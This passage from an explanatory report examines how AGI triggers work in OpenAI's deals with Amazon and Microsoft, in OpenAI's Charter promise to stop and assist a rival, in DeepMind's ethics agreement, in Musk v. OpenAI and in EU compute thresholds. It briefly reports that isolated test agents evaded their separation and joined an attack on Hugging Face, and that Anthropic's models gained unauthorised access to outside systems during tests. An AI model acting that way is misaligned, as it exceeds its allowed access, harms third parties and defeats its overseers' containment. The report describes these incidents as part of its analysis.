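The redacted "Specified Event" may have been connected with the same dispute. The visible clauses show that it could begin and later end, that OpenAI's senior managers might learn of it only after it had happened, and that it could delay payment while it lasted. A legal challenge by Microsoft or an investigation by a regulator would fit that description, but nothing public identifies the event.

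### What a declaration would have been worth

Under the Microsoft contract, a finding of AGI would have let OpenAI keep money or technology that it otherwise had to share. If Amazon's milestone was AGI, a finding would have brought OpenAI new money from Amazon. OpenAI had a reason to favor a finding in both cases, but Amazon had less reason than Microsoft to oppose one because it would have received shares in return.

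How much weaker depends on what the shares were worth at the time. If OpenAI's value had risen by half since February, Amazon would have paid $35 billion for shares worth $52.5 billion, and it would have wanted to buy them whether or not OpenAI had reached AGI. If OpenAI's value had fallen by 40%, the shares would have been worth $21 billion. Amazon would have lost $14 billion by buying them, so it would have had a strong reason to dispute the milestone.

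Investors would probably value OpenAI more highly if it had plainly achieved AGI. A serious dispute was therefore likely only if OpenAI claimed the milestone and investors were unimpressed. OpenAI would have gained most from forcing the sale when its value had dropped and it was short of cash, which is also when outsiders would have had most reason to doubt the claim.

The deadline strengthened the incentive towards the end. Under the letter, reaching the milestone early in December 2028 would have brought OpenAI $35 billion in new capital, while reaching it in January 2029 would have brought none. Any room for judgement in the definition would have mattered most in those last weeks.

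Amazon also had a large investment in one of OpenAI's competitors, which Microsoft did not have when it signed with OpenAI in 2019. At the end of March 2026, Amazon valued its holdings in Anthropic at about $74 billion, well above its whole commitment to OpenAI. It would not have wanted to be seen agreeing that Anthropic's main competitor had reached AGI first.

These incentives were never tested. OpenAI is not known to have given notice of the milestone. Amazon had already paid the $35 billion by the time Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" in September, so he was not trying to unlock that money.

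### A trigger that outsiders cannot read

Amazon and OpenAI both had the full text, so secrecy did not necessarily make the trigger work any worse between them. The companies also had legitimate reasons to hide the definition. Google and Anthropic could have learned from a published milestone what OpenAI expected to build and roughly when. Publication might also have put public pressure on anyone the contract appointed to test the system.

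Because the definition is secret, outsiders can learn little from the trigger. If the definition were public and Amazon had bought the shares because OpenAI met it, outsiders would know that a well-informed company had accepted the result with billions of dollars at stake. That would be better evidence than an executive's remark at a product launch, but still imperfect, because Amazon might have accepted a doubtful claim to get the shares.

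Because the definition was not public, outsiders could not tell why Amazon had paid. Someone who believed The Information's report in February and read in July that Amazon had paid in full, although OpenAI had not gone public, could reasonably have concluded that OpenAI had reached AGI. That conclusion would apparently have been wrong, but Amazon's published documents do not correct it. Amazon could have prevented the confusion with one sentence saying that it had bought the shares by choice, which would not have required revealing the milestone.

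Researchers also could not examine the test, so they could not judge whether it was too easy or compare it with the results of GPT-6 Astra. The companies could have changed the definition by written agreement, and outsiders reading the redacted contract could not have known what had changed.

Amazon's milestone is less likely than Microsoft's 2019 definition to become public through a lawsuit, because Amazon's obligation ended when it paid, leaving the two companies nothing to litigate over it. OpenAI may have to file its important contracts when it goes public, but it could ask to redact the milestone's wording.

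## Safety promises that depend on AGI at OpenAI and DeepMind

The Microsoft contract, and reportedly the Amazon one, tied money and technology to the arrival of AGI. OpenAI and DeepMind have also made commitments meant to restrain the developer as AGI gets closer. In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing if a responsible rival was ahead of it in building AGI. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and the two reportedly signed an agreement that put any AGI under the control of an ethics board.

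### The promise to stop and assist

OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it feared a late race to AGI that would leave no time for safety precautions. If another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI planned to settle the details case by case, but suggested that a typical condition might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

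According to *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, an online summary of a New Yorker article, Dario Amodei helped draft the promise while he led OpenAI's safety team. He later co-founded Anthropic, which is now the most obvious candidate for OpenAI's help. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the promise, along with a cap on investors' returns, as part of a structure designed to give the company the right incentives. OpenAI has since abolished the cap.

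The promise is a weak trigger in all five parts. The Charter defines AGI, in words later reused in the Microsoft contract, but not "value-aligned". A rival could be careful about accidents and still want to use AGI in ways that OpenAI's staff would oppose. The two-year test makes "comes close" more precise, but OpenAI said only that this test "might" be typical, so the company could choose another.

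The Charter does not specify who decides whether a competitor deserves OpenAI's help. In practice OpenAI would decide, and it would lose the most by answering yes. The best evidence would be the rival's unreleased models and research plans, which OpenAI cannot normally see. Even afterwards, nobody could check OpenAI's estimate of the rival's chances of building AGI. If OpenAI put them at 45% and the rival succeeded 18 months later, the estimate might still have been reasonable.

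What OpenAI would then do is just as unclear. It might stop training new models but keep selling the old ones, or it might hand over its engineers and computers. The rival would have to agree to any of this, and a pact between two leading companies to stop competing could breach competition law. If OpenAI refused to help, the rival would have no contract to sue on.

Keeping the promise would have cost OpenAI little in 2018, when it had no products. By 2026 the company owed its cloud suppliers huge sums and was preparing to sell shares to the public, so the promise, like Microsoft's AGI clause, had become far more expensive to honour.

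### The two-year test in late 2026

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its timelines in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026. All the update's authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a large deliberate slowdown. They put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. The Charter's two-year window, counted from that month, ends almost a year after that cutoff, and the Charter's definition of AGI requires AI to outperform people only at "most economically valuable work". Even the more cautious authors might therefore put the chance of AGI within the Charter's window above one half.

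But those are the odds that somebody builds AGI, and the Charter's condition is about a particular project. Suppose there is a 60% chance that at least one company succeeds within two years, and that three companies are equally well placed. Each then has a 20% chance of being first, well below even. If all three would finish within a few months of each other, however, each has close to a 60% chance of succeeding within the two years. The suggested condition mentions only "success", which fits the higher figure, but the words "before we do" fit the lower one.

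The table applies the promise to Anthropic.

| Condition | Reason to think it is met | Reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| A value-aligned, safety-conscious project | One of its founders ran OpenAI's safety team and helped to write the promise | Its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests |
| Close to building AGI | The AI Futures Project's forecasts | Nadella's view in February 2026 that AGI was not close |
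| Ahead of OpenAI | Claude Fable 5.1 beat GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index in September | OpenAI had a stronger model that it had not released |
| Better-than-even odds within two years | Several companies may succeed at about the same time | Its chance of finishing first may be much lower |

Nobody is known to have ruled on any of these conditions. Statements by OpenAI's leaders complicate the third. Altman said in August that by the end of the year he expected the company to have an internal system he would call AGI, and Brockman said in September that he thought "we're there". If Brockman was right, no rival can now come close to AGI before OpenAI does, so the promise has lapsed, even though OpenAI made it because AGI might be dangerous.

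### New principles beside the old Charter

On 26 April 2026, the day before Microsoft and OpenAI announced the contract without an AGI trigger, OpenAI published five new principles. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) lists democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability, and does not mention stopping or assisting. The closest passage describes "periods" when OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is vaguer than the Charter because it gives no odds and makes no commitment to stop competing. It is also broader, because it could apply while OpenAI was in the lead.

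Euronews (2026) took the new principles to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That went further than Altman, who did not withdraw the Charter. In September, the promise to step aside was still on OpenAI's website, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring. The campaign added that the company had given little public sign of how it now regarded the promise. Since June, OpenAI (2026) has told policymakers that the five new principles guide its work. Altman promised to be open about when, how and why the company's principles change, but he did not explain how the new principles fit with the Charter.

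There is a respectable argument for dropping the promise. If two of the strongest developers joined forces, they would end a race but concentrate power, which the Charter also warns against. Altman wrote on his blog that AGI has a "ring of power" to it, and that the answer is to share the technology so that nobody holds the ring. OpenAI could make this argument openly and amend the Charter, but it has left the promise in place and moved on to other ideas, such as the shared limits on superintelligence that its *People must remain in control of the future* proposed in November.

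### What the attorneys general preserved

The promise might have disappeared in 2025 if the attorneys general of California and Delaware had not intervened. Both supervise charities, and Delaware's represents a charity's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. Both could have opposed OpenAI's restructuring in court, but in late October they agreed not to object in return for a list of commitments.

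One of OpenAI's commitments in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) was that its new company, OpenAI Group PBC, would publish the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use" to carry out its mission. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) has slightly stronger wording, referring to the company "using the principles". A lawyer in the Delaware office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got".

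Sources disagree about how binding this makes the promise. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with the lawyer Tyler Whitmer, describes it as still binding. But Whitmer also signed Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), whose signatories wrote that the promise would have to be in the company's certificate of incorporation to be legally binding, and it isn't.

California might be able to enforce the promise, because a San Francisco court can hear disputes under the California agreement. But the state would have to persuade a judge that a rival met conditions nobody is responsible for assessing, and that a company can breach a "principle". OpenAI might also be able to remove the promise by editing the Charter. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval and must give California 21 days' notice before changing its mission, but the agreement doesn't apply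 either requirement to Charter changes.

The attorneys general got firmer terms on safety in general. On "safety and security issues", the company's directors may consider only the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit keeps a Safety and Security Committee, which can require changes to a model or halt its release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board.

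None of these powers depends on AGI. The committee can stop a model that nobody would call AGI, without finding that it has met any threshold. This avoids disputes over what counts as AGI, but the protection then depends on how well informed the members are and whether they are willing to use their powers.

If the promise to stop and assist counts as a safety issue, the directors could not reject it to protect shareholders, but if they treated it as a question of business strategy, they could weigh the losses. The Charter lists the promise under "Long-term safety", which suggests that it is a safety issue. However, OpenAI has not publicly explained how far "safety and security" extends, as Not For Private Gain pointed out in September 2026. The committee could probably carry out only part of the promise, since its listed powers include halting OpenAI's releases but not ordering the company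 to help a competitor.

The agreements also left nobody with the job of determining whether AGI has been reached. Under the old structure, that job belonged to the nonprofit's board, and OpenAI had said that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". The California agreement mentions AGI several times, for example where it entitles Kolter to information about the safety of AGI, but no right or duty in it begins when AGI arrives. Not For Private Gain concluded that the nonprofit's remaining control over AGI consists of its safety powers and its power to appoint and remove the company's directors. When the agreements were made, the Microsoft contract still required a determination. It has not required one since April 2026, and no body at OpenAI is publicly known to have the job.

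OpenAI's restructuring did include a precise trigger, but it concerns the nonprofit's financial stake. The nonprofit received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Anyone who knows the share price can check that condition. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that this right gives the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed when caution would serve the public better.

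### The committee's first year

Not For Private Gain reviewed each commitment in September 2026. The signatories came from two advocacy groups and regard the restructuring as a major loss for the public, but they credited OpenAI where they thought it had complied. Kolter testified in the Musk trial that his committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, had caused other delays by requesting more data, and had met no resistance.

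Their most serious criticism concerned an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July. During a test, about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping the test "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed such tests three days later.

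The review rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the duty to consider only the mission. The incident is good evidence of poor judgement but weaker evidence of a breach, because people who care only about safety can also misjudge a risk. To show a breach, the attorneys general would need records of why the staff carried on. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee its investigation, but it is not known whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings.

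The criticisms of the committee's independence are easier to check. Its members are part-time directors, and the review found no public evidence that they had their own staff. Nine of the nonprofit's ten directors also sat on the company's board. OpenAI had until late October to give the nonprofit a second director who was not on the company's board, and in September it had not yet named one. A year earlier, Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that OpenAI did not respond when asked how it would protect the nonprofit's independence. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

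The wording of the mission also matters because the directors may consider only the mission when they decide on safety issues. Gioino (2026) reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the company dropped the word "safely" when it restructured. But Delaware's announcement still describes the mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of AGI, which would support a director who wanted to put safety first.

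Not For Private Gain also asked OpenAI to confirm, in the first annual report required by the agreements, that it still stands by its promise to stop and assist, and to describe its preparations. Even a short answer could fill two of the largest gaps in the Charter if OpenAI named the people who would estimate a rival's chances and the evidence they would use.

### DeepMind's unpublished agreement

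DeepMind's founders seem to have settled who would control its AGI before they sold the company to Google. The main public account is Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article in The Economist's magazine 1843. A person familiar with the transaction told Hodson that the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the acquisition. The agreement put DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it might be created, under the control of a panel called the Ethics Board. DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about the agreement, but told Hodson that ethics oversight had been a priority from the company's earliest days.

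On this account, the agreement was stronger than OpenAI's promise because it was a contract and named a body in advance. But another source told Hodson that all three of DeepMind's founders sat on the board. If so, the agreement was better suited to protecting DeepMind from Google than the public from DeepMind. Neither the other members' names nor any definition of "core AGI technology" is public. Without a definition, Google could have argued that each new system was merely a useful product, and the board might never have gained control of anything.

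The case of DeepMind's health division shows how little an oversight panel can do without legal powers. DeepMind had appointed an Independent Review Panel of outside experts to scrutinise its work with British hospitals. One member, Mike Bracken, resigned in 2017, reportedly because he thought the panel was more for show than real oversight, though its chair defended it as unusually open. In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the division would join Google, after giving its partner hospitals three days' notice. The comparison with the Ethics Board is imperfect because that board supposedly had contractual control, but nobody outside the companies can check how much.

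DeepMind later tried to win more legal independence from Google, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the attempt had failed. According to The Verge's summary of the story, another ethics board, "staffed mostly by senior Google executives", would oversee DeepMind's future work. The Journal did not mention the status of the original board. The two companies have not said publicly whether they cancelled the earlier agreement, replaced it or left it in force.

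## Musk v. OpenAI and the question of whether GPT-4 was AGI

Outsiders have almost no way to enforce the promises that OpenAI and DeepMind made about AGI. Elon Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's by suing the company, Altman and Brockman in a California state court on 29 February 2024. He asked for a ruling that GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023, was AGI. OpenAI's board had made no such finding, and Microsoft was already selling products built on the model.

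Newer models have long since overtaken GPT-4, so the case now matters only for the legal questions of how a court would have decided whether GPT-4 was AGI and why no court did.

### The request

The argument in Musk's *Complaint* (2024) runs as follows:

1. When Musk helped to found OpenAI in 2015, Altman and Brockman agreed with him that it would be a nonprofit, would develop AGI for the benefit of humanity, and would keep its technology open unless safety required otherwise. Musk called this the Founding Agreement.
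2. OpenAI later licensed technology to Microsoft, but only technology that fell short of AGI.
3. GPT-4 is AGI, so Microsoft's licence does not cover it.
4. OpenAI's board had the job of deciding when the company had reached AGI. But in November 2023 Altman and Microsoft forced out most of the directors, and the new ones had neither the expertise nor the independence to decide against Microsoft.
5. The court should therefore declare that GPT-4 is AGI and order OpenAI to make its technology public.

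Musk wrote that with the new board in place, AGI would "always be a day away", like "Tomorrow" in the musical *Annie*. He wanted the same ruling on Q*, an unreleased OpenAI system he knew about from Reuters, although he conceded that it was unclear what Q* was.

Musk's evidence on GPT-4 consisted mainly of exam results and a research paper. GPT-4 had scored in the 90th percentile on the US bar exam and the 99th on the verbal part of the GRE, a test for graduate school applicants. It had also scored 77% on an exam for advanced sommeliers. In the paper, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, Microsoft's own researchers wrote that GPT-4 "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI.

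The paper was the better evidence because its authors worked for Microsoft, the company that would lose most if GPT-4 was AGI. But they wrote that GPT-4 could be viewed as an incomplete version of AGI, which on an ordinary reading means that it was not yet AGI. They also described its performance as "strikingly close to human-level", which falls short of the definition that Musk took from OpenAI's website. That definition, which matches the one in the Microsoft contract, requires a system to outperform humans.

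Musk came closest to OpenAI's definition of AGI when he wrote that GPT-4 surpassed people at "a wide variety of economically valuable tasks", but the definition requires most such work, and a wide variety can be much less than that. The exam results were further from the definition because exams test knowledge that a job requires, not the job itself. A sommelier, for example, must taste wine, which GPT-4 cannot do. Musk offered nothing to show that GPT-4 was "highly autonomous", as the definition requires. He also pointed out a weakness in this type of model, which produces its answers piece by piece and cannot go back to correct a mistake.

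Musk also gave a looser definition of AGI, "a machine having intelligence for a wide variety of tasks like a human". It is much easier to argue that GPT-4 met this definition, but Microsoft's licence did not use it as the test for AGI.

The Decoder's *Elon Musk thinks GPT-4 is AGI, sues OpenAI* identified as central the sentence in which Musk called GPT-4 "an AGI algorithm". He made that statement "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for allegations that their client believes but does not know first-hand. The Decoder added that GPT-4 reasoned poorly on other tests, such as the GAIA benchmark.

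### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI responded within a week. In *Defendants' Application for Complex Designation* (2024), a request for a dedicated judge, its lawyers quoted Musk's looser definition and denied in an aside ("when it does not") that GPT-4 met it. They gave no evidence, though a procedural request would not normally include any. They focused on the first step of Musk's argument, writing that there was no Founding Agreement and that the documents he relied on, a certificate of incorporation and a few emails, contained no promises to him.

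They also warned that Musk, who by then had his own AI company, would use the lawsuit to get access to OpenAI's confidential records and technology. This concern was reasonable, because testing GPT-4 thoroughly against the definition would have required information that a competitor would value.

A ruling that GPT-4 was AGI would have freed it from Microsoft's licence. This might have helped OpenAI, except that Musk wanted the technology to go to the public and OpenAI still depended on Microsoft's money and computers. Both companies therefore needed GPT-4 not to be AGI, and only Musk wanted the court to rule that it was.

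In April 2025, in its answer to Musk's second lawsuit, OpenAI (2025) wrote that people had hailed GPT-4 as a breakthrough "on the path to AGI", which fits its earlier denial. It described AGI as systems that are "generally smarter than humans" and can outperform them at most economically valuable work. This description adds "generally smarter than humans" to the definition in the Microsoft contract and omits "highly autonomous". The passage was only background, but if OpenAI's board had declared AGI soon afterwards, Microsoft's lawyers could have asked whether the system was generally smarter than humans.

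### How the question dropped out

Musk withdrew the state lawsuit before any court had ruled on whether GPT-4 was AGI. He filed a new one in federal court on 5 August 2024, with a much longer list of claims. In October 2025, OpenAI asked the judge in its *Notice of Motion and Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) to reject four of them without a trial: fraud, constructive fraud, unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust. Musk dropped the fraud claims in April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*.

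The two remaining claims were about OpenAI's conduct as a charity. The court had to decide whether Musk's dealings with the other founders had created a charitable trust, meaning a binding duty to use the organisation's assets for a charitable purpose, and whether Altman and Brockman had broken it and enriched themselves. Microsoft was now a defendant too, but only on the claim that it had helped them break the trust. The judge could resolve these claims without deciding whether any model was AGI.

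Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers split the trial into two phases, liability and remedies, and gave the jury only an advisory role in the first. Berg (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Musk OK With Bifurcated Trial And Advisory Jury* that Musk, OpenAI and Microsoft all agreed to this. The liability phase began on 28 April.

AGI came up constantly at the trial because it is central to OpenAI's mission, but the lawyers rarely discussed it directly. The Information reported that the judge reassured jurors that "this isn't a technical case" like a patent dispute and told them it was about broken promises. She also stopped both sides from detailing the dangers of AGI, saying this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence".

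Witnesses could still talk about AGI as a motive. Altman testified that he and his co-founders started OpenAI partly because they thought no one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are". Jurors could weigh this without knowing what AGI was or how close GPT-4 had come to it. The judge's limits were sensible for the claims she had to try, but they don't show how she would have handled a request to declare a model AGI.

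### The verdict

On 18 May the nine jurors deliberated for about two hours and found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted their finding and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). On the verdict form, the jurors answered only the questions about the time limit (The Decoder, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality*, 2026), so they did not decide whether OpenAI had broken any promise.

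The time limit would have been less of a problem for Musk's original argument about AGI. Goldman gives the limit as three years, so a suit filed in August 2024 could reach back to August 2021. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and nobody could have complained before then that Microsoft was selling it. Musk would still have had to prove that the Founding Agreement existed.

Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Shari Diamond, a law professor who studies juries, told Bloomberg Law (*Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal*, 2026) that an advisory verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court, so Musk would have to challenge the judge's own finding. The judge has said that the timing was a question of fact and that substantial evidence supported the jury, and appeals courts seldom overturn such findings.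 No ruling on an appeal is publicly known. A win would revive only the claims that went to trial, and the court still wouldn't have to decide whether GPT-4 was AGI.

### Who could have asked

Normally only the parties to a contract, or people it was meant to benefit, can ask a court to enforce it. Musk was not a party to Microsoft's licence. He had given OpenAI more than $44 million by his own count, but a donation does not by itself entitle the donor to have a judge interpret the charity's later contracts. He therefore needed the Founding Agreement, so OpenAI's lawyers attacked it first.

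Musk also left Microsoft out of the state lawsuit. Courts generally cannot bind a company that had no chance to defend itself, so Microsoft could probably have ignored a declaration about its licence and argued the question again. OpenAI and Microsoft were the parties best placed to ask for a ruling, and in 2024 neither wanted one. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have sued over OpenAI's mission, but they negotiated instead.

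The board's role was another obstacle, because OpenAI's directors had not yet made any decision that a judge could review for good faith. Even a judge who shared Musk's suspicions about them might have preferred to order independent directors to consider the question, and they could have reached the answer Musk was trying to avoid.

### How a court would have decided

If the request had reached trial, each side would have hired AI researchers as expert witnesses to write reports and answer the other side's questions under oath. The judge could have excluded any whose methods were unreliable. In March 2024, OpenAI expected this kind of dispute. Musk could have tried to call the Microsoft researchers who wrote *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* to ask what they meant by "incomplete".

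Experts could have testified about what GPT-4 could do, but the judge would probably have decided what the contract's definition meant. The court could also have appointed a neutral expert, who would have played much the same role as the panel that Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on in 2025.

Unlike such a panel, a court can decide a case even when the evidence is evenly balanced. Musk would have had the burden of proof, so he would have lost if the expert evidence had been equally convincing on both sides. But a ruling that he had failed to prove that GPT-4 was AGI would have been narrower than a ruling that it was not, and another plaintiff with better evidence could still have argued that it was.

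Any ruling on whether GPT-4 was AGI would have come late. The verdict came 38 months after GPT-4's release, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 108 days later. Microsoft and OpenAI had announced the end of the AGI trigger the day before the liability phase opened. By then, a declaration about GPT-4 could have affected claims over past sales, but it could hardly have changed what Microsoft was allowed to do next. Courts can move faster when they have to, and Musk might have asked for an early hearing on this question alone, but he would still have needed time to obtain OpenAI's records and have experts study them.

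### Courts and vague technical terms

Judges often rule on vague technical terms, including in patent disputes, the judge's own example of a technical case. In *Nautilus v. Biosig Instruments*, two companies disputed a patent on a heart-rate monitor for exercise machines. The patent described two electrodes in a "spaced relationship" but gave no distance. In 2014 the US Supreme Court held that a patent must define its scope with "reasonable certainty" for people skilled in the field, and sent the case back to the appeals court. That court found the phrase clear enough because an engineer could work out the limits from what the device had to do. The electrodes had to be close enough for one hand to touch both, and far enough apart not to act as a single electrode.

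Courts sometimes find a term too vague to apply. In *Interval Licensing v. AOL* (2014), the same appeals court ruled that patents on displaying information "in an unobtrusive manner" were invalid because what counts as unobtrusive depends on who is looking. Courts can also refuse to enforce a contract term if they cannot give it a definite meaning, though they try hard to avoid this when the parties have already acted on the deal.

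The definition of AGI in the Microsoft contract falls somewhere between the two. Anyone who chooses to count either jobs or wages can measure whether a system meets it, so the question is not a matter of taste. But no fact comparable to how a heart-rate monitor works rules out either choice. A judge would have had to look to the purpose of the contract, as the Delaware court did when it held Tyson to its purchase of IBP. OpenAI wanted to keep its most valuable technology out of any one company's hands, which might favour counting wages.

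Musk would probably have lost under every reasonable reading of the contract, because GPT-4 was far from doing most paid work on its own by any count. A judge would not have had to choose between those readings, so the ruling would have given little guidance on a later system that met the definition if work is measured by wages but not if it is measured by jobs.

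## Laws that use training compute in place of a definition of AGI

A court deciding whether GPT-4 was AGI would have had to interpret "most economically valuable work". Legislators in the European Union, California and New York avoided that difficulty in their rules for the most advanced AI models by using compute thresholds, which are based on the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), roughly one addition or multiplication. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP in the EU and 10^26 in the two states.

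A developer whose model crosses a threshold takes on extra duties, such as assessing the model's risks and reporting serious incidents, but the law does not classify the model as AGI. The question of whether a model meets the trigger also comes up far more often than it did under the AGI clause, because any large new model may cross a threshold. On Kaplow's reasoning, this frequency favours a rule.

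### Why legislators chose compute

The EU's AI Act has special rules for "general-purpose" models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission, which enforces these rules, concluded in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) that it could not feasibly list the capabilities such a model must have. It therefore normally treats a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10^23 FLOP and the model can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" and allows exceptions in both directions. For example, a model that took 10^24 FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech does not count as general-purpose.

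*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, lists four advantages of compute for regulators. Compute correlates with capability, developers can estimate it before training, and it tracks cost, so the rules fall on the developers with the most resources. Outsiders can also verify it, and companies that rent out chips might be able to do so without seeing a developer's secrets. Having an estimate before training is especially useful for safety, because nobody can test what a model does until it exists, and by then someone may already have stolen it or used it inside the company.

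The United States was the first country to adopt a compute threshold. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but California and New York later used the 10^26 figure in their own laws.

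### Working out the number

For a common type of language model, training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text the model learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is well above the EU's threshold but only 36% of the American one. Reaching the American threshold with the same model would take about 42 trillion tokens. The example is realistic, since Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024.

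An inspector could check the result by multiplying the number of chips, the training time in seconds, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed it achieved. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, 16,000 of them would take about 53 days to perform 3.6 × 10^25 operations. A developer that used that many chips for that long could not easily claim to have stayed below 10^25 operations.

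The simple formula can overestimate the training compute of models that use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token. The company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. With 37 billion parameters, the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU's threshold. With all 671 billion, it gives 6 × 10^25, well above the threshold. The lower figure is the better estimate because it reflects the operations the chips performed.

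Developers also need to know which operations to include. The European Commission wants them to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer privately generates 100 training examples and keeps the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a larger model from which it distils a smaller one. (In distillation, a developer trains a model to imitate another model's outputs.)

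The Commission accepts estimates of training compute that are accurate to within 30%, so a developer could properly report 8 × 10^24 FLOP when it had used 1.04 × 10^25, slightly more than the threshold. This uncertainty affects only models close to the threshold, whereas the choice between counting jobs and counting wages could decide whether a very capable system was AGI.

### The European presumption

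The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those "with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model falls into this category if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the European Commission designates it as having equivalent capabilities or impact. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", and presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

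The law thus uses a rule, the compute threshold, to determine which developers must come forward, and a standard to settle disputes about whether their models belong in the category. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Developers reserve chips long before they use them, so the Commission expects an estimate of training compute before the main training run begins. The developer of the 400-billion-parameter model would probably have to give notice before the model existed.

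The notification may include an argument that the model is an exception. The developer could submit benchmark results, or forecasts if training is unfinished, to show that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. The developer has the burden of proof, and the European Commission requires evidence that "manifestly" calls the presumption into question. Planned safeguards don't count, because in the Commission's view a model that needs them still poses a systemic risk. The developer's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. Before rejecting it, the Commission must send a draft decision and let the developer respond.

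"The most advanced models" are judged against other current models, and the Commission says the phrase does not refer to a fixed level of capability. A model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP might have been among the most advanced in 2024, but a developer releasing a model of similar ability today could reasonably argue that it was far behind. The Commission could compare such a model with others without deciding what general intelligence is.

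The Commission would still have to decide how many models count as the most advanced, and which tests to use. GPT-6 Astra scored barely higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the Artificial Analysis index but more than twice as high on AutomationBench. A developer with a model like Sol could cite the AutomationBench result to argue that its model was no longer at the frontier, and the Commission could cite the Artificial Analysis result to disagree.

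### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can also designate a model that took less than 10^25 FLOP to train. Annex XIII of the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists seven criteria:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or related measures such as cost and energy use
- the types of input and output
- benchmark results, autonomy and access to tools
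- impact on the EU market, which the Act presumes if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
- the number of registered end users

The Act comes closest to describing AGI in its criterion on benchmarks, which also covers a model's ability to learn new tasks. In its guidance on AI agents, the European Commission says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. But the Act doesn't weight the criteria, and it sets a threshold only for the number of business users. The Commission could therefore designate a capable model that took little compute to train, though the developer would struggle to predict the decision.

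Under *Article 90* of the EU's AI Act, a scientific panel of independent experts may send the European Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must identify the developer's point of contact and explain the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission then decides what to do. The panel planned by Microsoft and OpenAI, by contrast, could not have raised the question of AGI on its own initiative.

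Under Article 52, a developer with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a model's designation after six months, but only if the Commission designated the model under Annex XIII. There is no equivalent procedure for a model that qualified through its compute and later fell behind the frontier, even though the category is supposed to contain the most advanced models.

### Compute and revenue in the American laws

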